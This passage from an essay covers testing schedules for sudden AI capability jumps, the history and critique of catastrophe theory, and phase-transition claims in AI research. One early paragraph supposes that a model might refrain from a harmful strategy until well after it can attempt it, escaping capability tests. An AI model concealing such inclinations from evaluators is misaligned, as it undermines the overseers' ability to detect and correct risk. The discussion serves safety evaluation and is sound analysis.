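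Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's review before internal deployment relies mostly or entirely on evidence from copies of the model saved earlier in training. If such a copy had been trained with half the final model's compute, a rise with w = 2 could happen entirely between the copy Anthropic tested and the model it deployed internally.

Testing more often cannot reveal an ability that none of the tests cover. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's August report leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models, which are misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI did track cybersecurity, and it found Astra's possible Critical ability in that area the same month.

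Tests of ability can also miss a change in what the model is inclined to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Mowshowitz shares this concern, because a model may hold back from a harmful strategy until well after it becomes able to try it. The schedule would then have to catch two rises, one in ability and one in inclination, and the second might depend more on the model's situation than on its compute.

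### The price of a wide margin

The case for wide margins starts from the difference between the two possible mistakes. A developer that strengthens its safeguards too early loses time and money, while one that does so too late may have lost control of a model or let thieves copy it. Suppose a wider margin costs c, and there is a probability p that it prevents a harm of size H. It is worth having if

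pH > c.

If the harm is a thousand times the cost, a probability of just over one in a thousand is enough to justify a wide margin. So someone who thinks narrow jumps are unlikely can still favour a wide margin, especially since nobody has measured w for most dangerous abilities.

However, large margins require developers to put safeguards in place long before the ability arrives. When effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin means almost ten months and a 36-fold margin nearly 20. During that time, the developer might withhold a useful model or restrict legitimate research while its competitors carry on. Frequent thorough tests are also expensive. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, a developer needs about five tests at fourfold steps, ten at twofold steps and 38 at steps of 20 per cent. Anthropic's decision to lengthen its testing interval shows that testing more often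 can also make the tests worse, and a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability creates false confidence.

If abilities grow gradually, most of this spending adds little, because ordinary tests will show intermediate scores and the developer can respond to them. The evidence on language models gives this view some support, since graded scoring often reveals progress that strict scoring hides. With graded scores, the measured rise is more gradual, so more tests fall within it. But the developer has to know which ability to grade, and even a gradual rise may be too quick if the safeguards take a year to build.

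A mixed schedule avoids some of the trade-off by running light automated tests often and a thorough test whenever a result rises above the usual noise. The EU code's lighter tests make roughly this possible. The schedule works well for a broad rise with early signs, but for a narrow one the developer still needs a margin based on some other measurement.

Slower development would also help catch capabilities that rise sharply over a narrow range of compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, along with testing, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. Cutting growth in effective compute from 81-fold to ninefold a year would narrow the gap between six-monthly tests from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3, without extra tests. Pachocki's common limits would pause development instead.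 Either approach would also give developers more time to act on a warning, which more frequent testing alone cannot do.

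## Catastrophe theory in the 1970s

AI developers rely on testing schedules because they have no theory that predicts where sudden changes will occur. In the 1970s, many scientists hoped that mathematics would soon provide such a theory for almost every subject. The French mathematician René Thom had classified the ways a gradual change in conditions can produce a jump. Christopher Zeeman, of the University of Warwick, named the subject catastrophe theory and applied it to dog behaviour, stock markets and prison riots. By the end of the decade, other mathematicians had criticised these applications so effectively that most social scientists were dropping the theory. The dispute was over what could be concluded from Thom's theorem, which was itself correct.

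### Thom's theorem

Thom considered systems that settle at the lowest nearby point of a smooth landscape, as a marble settles in a bowl. Mathematicians call the landscape's height the potential, and in a mechanical system it is the energy. Changing a control parameter reshapes the landscape, which usually moves the marble's resting place only a little. But if the marble's valley disappears, the marble rolls into another one. Such a jump is a catastrophe in the mathematical sense, whether or not it does harm.

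Thom's theorem is that, with up to four control parameters, only seven types of catastrophe remain the same type when the landscape is slightly disturbed. *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine* explains that the theorem applies to systems that settle so fast that their movements before settling can be ignored. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, notes that Hassler Whitney had found the two simplest types by 1955, and credits Bernard Malgrange and John Mather with the rigorous proof of Thom's result.

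Counting terms roughly explains the number seven. If x is the distance from the resting point, the potential near the bottom of an ordinary valley looks like x², and a small disturbance only shifts the bottom. For the valley to disappear, the x² term has to vanish. One control parameter can remove that term, leaving x³. Two can remove x² and x³, leaving x⁴, and so on up to x⁶ with four. If the system can also move in a second direction, y, the terms x², xy and y² all have to vanish together, which takes at least three control parameters. A third direction would bring the number of such terms to six, too many for four control parameters to remove.

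| Catastrophe | Control parameters | State variables | Potential at the critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³ |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴ |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵ |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶ |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ |

The system can have far more than two variables. The mathematician Ian Stewart gives the example of a dog whose aggression takes a thousand measurements to describe. If there are only two control parameters, a single combination of those measurements is enough to describe the jump. This made the theorem very attractive to people who study brains and societies, because nobody can write down all the equations for those systems.

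In his 1972 book, Thom went well beyond what anyone had proved, conjecturing that catastrophes shape the developing embryo and extending the idea to language. Zeeman, in *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". The theorem does not support this claim, because it requires a potential and a small number of control parameters. Stewart, who defended the theory, later denied that it covers every kind of discontinuity.

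### The cusp

Most applications used the cusp, whose standard potential is

V = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx.

The system rests where the landscape is level, which means that

x³ − ax − b = 0.

If a is negative, this equation has one solution for every b, and x changes smoothly. If a is positive, there is a range of b with three solutions, which are two valleys and the hilltop between them. At the edge of that range, the hilltop merges with one of the valleys. There 3x² − a is also zero, and eliminating x from the two equations gives

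4a³ = 27b².

When a = 3, the condition becomes 108 = 27b², so the edges are at b = 2 and b = −2. Suppose the system starts in the lower valley and b slowly rises. At b = 0 the system is at x = −1.73, even though there is now an equally deep valley at x = 1.73. At b = 2 it has reached x = −1, where its valley disappears, and it jumps to x = 2. If b then falls, the system stays in the upper valley until b = −2, where it jumps from x = 1 to x = −2. For b between −2 and 2, the system's state depends on its history, which is the hysteresis that Rao and colleagues looked for in fine-tuned models.

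Zeeman called b the normal factor and a the splitting factor, because a larger a moves the two valleys further apart. A larger a also delays the jumps, which come at b = ±0.25 when a = 0.75 and at b = ±16 when a = 12.

These figures assume that the system stays in its valley until the valley disappears. As with any metastable state, noise may carry it over the hill earlier, so predicting when it will jump requires knowing about the noise, even if the potential is known exactly.

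The cusp is also an incomplete theory of phase transitions. With b = 0, the valleys lie at x = ±√a, so the order parameter grows as the square root of the distance from the critical point, as in mean-field theory. In real fluids, the difference in density between liquid and gas grows roughly as the cube root. Halving the distance from the critical temperature therefore reduces the difference to about 79 per cent of its previous value, rather than the 71 per cent the cusp predicts. The cusp gets this wrong because it ignores fluctuations, which matter most near a critical point.

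### The shape without the location

The theorem fixes the shape of a catastrophe only up to a smooth distortion of the axes. Suppose a is fixed at 3 and an experimenter controls b with a dial whose reading is u. If b = u − 5, the jumps come at u = 7 and u = 3. If b = (u − 50)/10, they come at 70 and 30. If b is the natural logarithm of u, they come at about 7.4 and 0.14. All three systems have the same cusp. An experimenter who knows only that there is a cusp can expect two jumps at different readings but cannot predict those readings. The theorem also applies only near the cusp point, and it does not specify how near.

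Catastrophe theory can predict where a system will jump if the system's potential can be measured. Zeeman demonstrated this with a machine anyone could build from a cardboard disc and two rubber bands. The disc is pinned to a board through its centre so that it can turn, and both bands are attached near its rim. The other end of one band is fixed to the board, and the user moves the free end of the other. The disc usually turns smoothly as the free end moves, but at some positions it suddenly swings over. The positions where this can happen form a diamond-shaped curve with four cusps. The potential is the energy stored in the rubber, so anyone who measures the stiffness and length of the bands can calculate the curve before moving the free end.

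### Dogs, markets and a prison

Zeeman's model of aggression in dogs had no such potential function. Following the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, he measured rage by how far a dog opens its mouth and fear by how far it flattens its ears. A dog that is only angry attacks, and one that is only afraid runs away. Zeeman argued that when a dog is both, attack and flight are both likely and indifference is the least likely response. In the cusp model, a grows with rage and fear together, and b grows with the difference between them. An angry dog that gradually becomes more afraid should therefore keep attacking for a while and then suddenly flee, and a frightened dog that becomes angrier should suddenly attack.

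This is a prediction about the order of events, and it may well be right. But Zeeman gave no figure for how frightened the dog must be before it flees. He also admitted that the model did not yet explain the behaviour. He suggested that the valleys correspond to stable patterns of brain activity, though nobody had measured these patterns.

Zeeman's stock-market model, first published in 1974, used the rate at which prices rise or fall as the state variable. Excess demand for shares was the normal factor, and the share of the market held by speculators was the splitting factor. When speculators hold a large share, a small fall in demand can tip a rising market into a crash. The crash drives speculators away, which lowers the splitting factor, so the market recovers smoothly. The model explains why crashes are sudden and recoveries slow, but it doesn't give the proportion of speculators that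 is dangerous.

Zeeman did use data for his model of prison riots, taken from Gartree, an English prison that had serious disturbances in 1972. *A model for prison disturbances* (Zeeman 1975), a report he wrote with others and published through the Directorate of Psychological Services in London, was an early version of this work. According to Rosser, the model's control parameters were tension and alienation. Tension was the sum of sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits, while alienation was punishment plus segregation. The researchers plotted the prison's record on these axes and interpreted the scattered points as lying on two cusp surfaces.

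Nobody knows how to weight the parts of such a sum. Suppose one week has 30 cases of sickness, 20 applications and 10 welfare visits, and another has 10, 20 and 30. Both score 60 for tension. If sickness counts double, the first week scores 90 and the second 70, but if welfare visits count double instead, the scores swap. A threshold on this axis therefore depends on an arbitrary choice by the researchers.

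Zeeman's most ambitious example in 1976 was anorexia, which he modelled with the butterfly catastrophe. In his model, trance therapy created a third stable state between fasting and gorging, from which the patient could return to normal eating. As support, he mentioned a survey of 1,000 patients in which only those treated by his collaborator, the therapist J. Hevesi, said they were completely cured. Even if the therapy worked, its success would not show that the butterfly catastrophe described the illness.

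The press was enthusiastic about catastrophe theory. *New Scientist* introduced its readers to the seven catastrophes in 1975, and the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold later recalled that magazines such as *Newsweek* had reported a revolution comparable to the invention of calculus. Rosser suggests that radical politics and jumps in food and oil prices contributed to the enthusiasm by making sudden upheaval seem plausible. Arnold's own book was less reverent. The review *V. I. Arnold, Catastrophe Theory* mentions its joke model of a scientist's work, in which a catastrophe can follow if enthusiasm grows faster than technique.

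### The attack and the replies

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published their critique in *Nature* in 1977 and a longer version in the philosophy journal *Synthese* the following year. Gina Kolata reported on the controversy in *Science* in 1977, under the headline "The Emperor Has No Clothes". Stephen Smale, a Fields medallist who had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman earlier in the decade, reviewed Zeeman's collected papers for the American Mathematical Society (Smale 1978). He thought the theory had limited substance and that its promoters had given a false picture of its power.

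Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used a model of war as an example. In Zeeman's version, a threatened nation may make concession after concession and then suddenly declare war, while one facing rising costs may escalate and then suddenly surrender. They objected that such a model is "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". People already knew that wars start suddenly, and representing this with a folded surface did not help them predict when.

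Stewart replied in *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983), a review of the field for the US Navy. He pointed out that Ohm's law also only restates the measurements on a piece of wire, yet it gave physicists the concept of resistance, which they could compare between materials. His best example is a study of sunfish. Zeeman had predicted that a fish guarding its nest would attack an intruder at one distance and give up the chase only at a greater one. Researchers tested this in a Canadian lake with a wooden dummy. The fish attacked when the dummy came within about 13 centimetres and stopped when it was about 18 centimetres away. The result also suggested a new possibility, that neighbouring territories could leave lanes between them where other fish could swim unharmed.

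The sunfish study is a good answer to the charge that the models were empty, but it shows their limits. Zeeman's model predicted only which of the two distances would be greater, and the figures of 13 and 18 centimetres came from the experiment.

Zahler and Sussmann also accused Zeeman of inventing quantities, particularly in the Gartree study. Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory, thinks most of this criticism was valid. He is less convinced by their argument that some surface can always be fitted to a set of points, so a local fit never confirms the overall shape. He thinks this argument would rule out almost any statistical test of a curved relationship. Stewart conceded more, noting that a circle, a square, two crossed diagonals and two parallel lines all fit four points at the corners of a square equally well, and that only further data can distinguish them.

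By 1983 researchers had better data for a few cases. Stewart and the psychologist Peter Peregoy showed students drawings that could be seen as either a man's face or a kneeling woman, and asked them to rate each one from −5 to 5. A cusp fitted the ratings better than any linear model. They then showed the drawings in sequence, so that the man gradually turned into the woman. On the first pass, the students kept seeing the man for longer, as expected from hysteresis. When the sequence was reversed, they switched slightly before the point where both interpretations were equally favoured, because they had learned to expect the change. The location of the jump therefore depended on experience, even though a cusp fitted the ratings well.

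The most practical success that Stewart describes was in treating patients after surgery for an overactive thyroid. About one in three developed an underactive thyroid, because the pituitary gland had stopped responding to a hormone from the brain. Fritz Seif at the University of Tübingen saw signs of a cusp in 422 measurements, which suggested injecting another hormone until the gland jumped back to its responsive state, and then stopping. Stewart reports that the treatment worked. Seif did not need to know the threshold in advance because he could continue the injections until the jump happened, but this method cannot be used by someone who wants to avoid a jump.

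Other objections concerned the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a potential, and in most of the social sciences nobody could show that one existed. The economist Yves Balasko, who had used the theory himself, eventually sided with the critics on this point. The theorem also rules out time as a control parameter, as John Guckenheimer had pointed out in 1973, but many applications treated it as one. Thom answered that a catastrophe could be part of a larger system that includes time. Rosser accepts this in principle but thinks it would be very hard to check in practice. The seven types also cover only jumps between fixed resting states. Zeeman himself had noted that the brain has rhythms, which are not resting states, so the theory was incomplete for the organ his models of behaviour relied on.

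The criticism of the stock-market model looks weaker now than it did in the 1970s. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because its speculators followed trends instead of forming rational expectations. Many economists would have agreed in 1977. In 1983 the economist Roy Weintraub wrote that there was no evidence that traders believed tomorrow's price depended on past prices. After the Dow Jones index fell 22 per cent on 19 October 1987, economists became much more willing to consider models with trend-followers. Rosser concludes that Zeeman's main insight, that stability depends on the balance between two kinds of trader, was sound. However, the crash did not show that the model could forecast, because nobody had used it to estimate how many trend-followers would make the market unstable.

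Thom largely sided with the critics on practical matters. In 1983 he wrote that their main criticism was "in essence well founded", though he still valued the theory as a way to understand and classify similar situations. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* similarly grants that the theory's practical results are limited but argues that it is philosophically important. Zeeman had always wanted more from the theory. In 1976 he wrote that only experiments could show the method's true worth, and he expected them within a decade, but few researchers carried them out.

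### What survived

Catastrophe theory did best where scientists already had equations. When a curved surface reflects or bends light, the rays concentrate along bright lines called caustics, such as the cusp on a sunlit cup of coffee. The physicist Michael Berry used the umbilic catastrophes to predict new features of caustics and confirmed them by experiment. In this case the potential comes from the laws of optics, so physicists could calculate where the bright lines would fall.

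Engineers were in a similar position with buckling. If somebody presses on the ends of a thin strip, it stays straight up to a critical force and then bends one way or the other. Leonhard Euler found this force in the eighteenth century. For a strip whose ends are free to turn, it is

P = π²EI/L²,

where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length, and I is the width times the cube of the thickness, divided by 12. For a steel ruler 30 centimetres long, 25 millimetres wide and 1 millimetre thick, this gives about 46 newtons, the weight of 4.7 kilograms. The cusp describes what happens around that point, including how a sideways load can make the bent ruler snap through to the other side. But the 46 newtons come from Euler's formula and the properties of steel.

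The mathematics of catastrophe theory is now part of bifurcation theory, the study of how a system's behaviour changes qualitatively as its conditions vary. Thom's fold is the common type of tipping point for which critical slowing down gives a warning. Ecologists still use folds and cusps to model fisheries and polluted lakes, often under other names. Rosser describes a 2003 study of lake pollution that relies on a cusp from Thom's book without mentioning catastrophe theory. He thinks economists went too far in abandoning the theory and wants them to use it where its conditions hold.

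In one of the few attempts to estimate a cusp from economic data, two economists fitted a cusp to American unemployment and expected inflation between 1957 and 1983. They placed the cusp point at about 7 per cent for each. Unlike the Gartree study, theirs gave definite values on measured axes. But the data already included the jumps of the 1970s, so these values were not a forecast.

### From catastrophes to phase transitions in AI

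Current AI research most closely resembles catastrophe theory when it borrows a respected mathematical term without meeting its conditions. Zeeman's models required a potential, and a strict phase transition requires a quantity that grows towards infinity. Hong and Hong claimed a strict phase transition from a single size of model. Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability, like the war model, describes a jump without explaining it.

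Neural networks meet one of Thom's conditions better than dogs do, because training pushes a network's parameters downhill on a function that researchers can calculate, the loss plus any penalty. But developers usually stop training before the network has settled, and batches of examples add noise. Many settings of the parameters can also give the same loss, so the lowest region may be more like a long valley floor than a point, and Thom's classification does not cover that case. Knowing the function also has not made the timing of jumps easy to calculate. In Ersoy and Wiesner's network of 170 parameters, the barrier inferred from waiting times was about fifty times higher than the calculated one.

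Catastrophe theory offers a useful test for claims about AI. A smooth change of axes can make a curve steeper or gentler, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues made sudden abilities look gradual, but it cannot merge two separate stable states into one. Hysteresis and different outcomes under the same conditions are therefore better evidence of a real catastrophe than a steep graph. Zhao and colleagues found separate groups of successful and unsuccessful models that differed only in their random seed. This may indicate a catastrophe, but such groups can also arise if some runs need longer. In fine-tuning, the apparent hysteresis disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

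The groups of AI agents studied by De Marzo and colleagues are a true cusp with measured axes. Their equation was m = tanh(β(m + h)), where m is the balance of opinion, β measures conformity and h is each agent's bias. For small m, it is approximately

m³ − 3(β − 1)m − 3βh = 0,

which is the standard cusp with a = 3(β − 1) and b = 3βh. If β is 2, then a is 3, and the jumps at b = ±2 correspond to a bias of ±0.33. The full equation puts them at ±0.27. The standard cusp has the right shape but places the threshold about 25 per cent too far out, because m is not small when the group tips. Some smooth distortion of the axes would correct this, but finding it requires the full equation, which already gives the answer.

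AI researchers also have much better measurements than Zeeman had. Computing power, the number of training examples and loss all have definite values, whereas the measure of tension at Gartree depended on what its inventors chose to add together. However, a model that fits past data doesn't necessarily forecast well, even when its variables are well measured. OpenAI paired abilities with losses after the abilities had appeared, much as the economists located their cusp at 7 per cent after the events.

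Guckenheimer's complaint about time also applies to AI studies that treat training steps as the control parameter. Varma and colleagues avoided the problem by varying dataset size instead.

The greatest difference is that AI experiments can be repeated. Nobody could rerun the events of 1972 at Gartree prison with less segregation, but Howe trained small models over a hundred times and wrote down his forecasts first. Zeeman hoped for this kind of testing but seldom got it. The largest models can't be tested this way because developers train them only once, so claims about sudden changes in them still rest on a single history, as Zeeman's account of the prison did.

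Zahler and Sussmann were right about most of the applications of catastrophe theory, but they dismissed the idea of trend-following speculators because of an economic theory that was then in fashion. Sceptics of phase-transition arguments in AI could make a similar mistake by dismissing a real mechanism because people describe it loosely.
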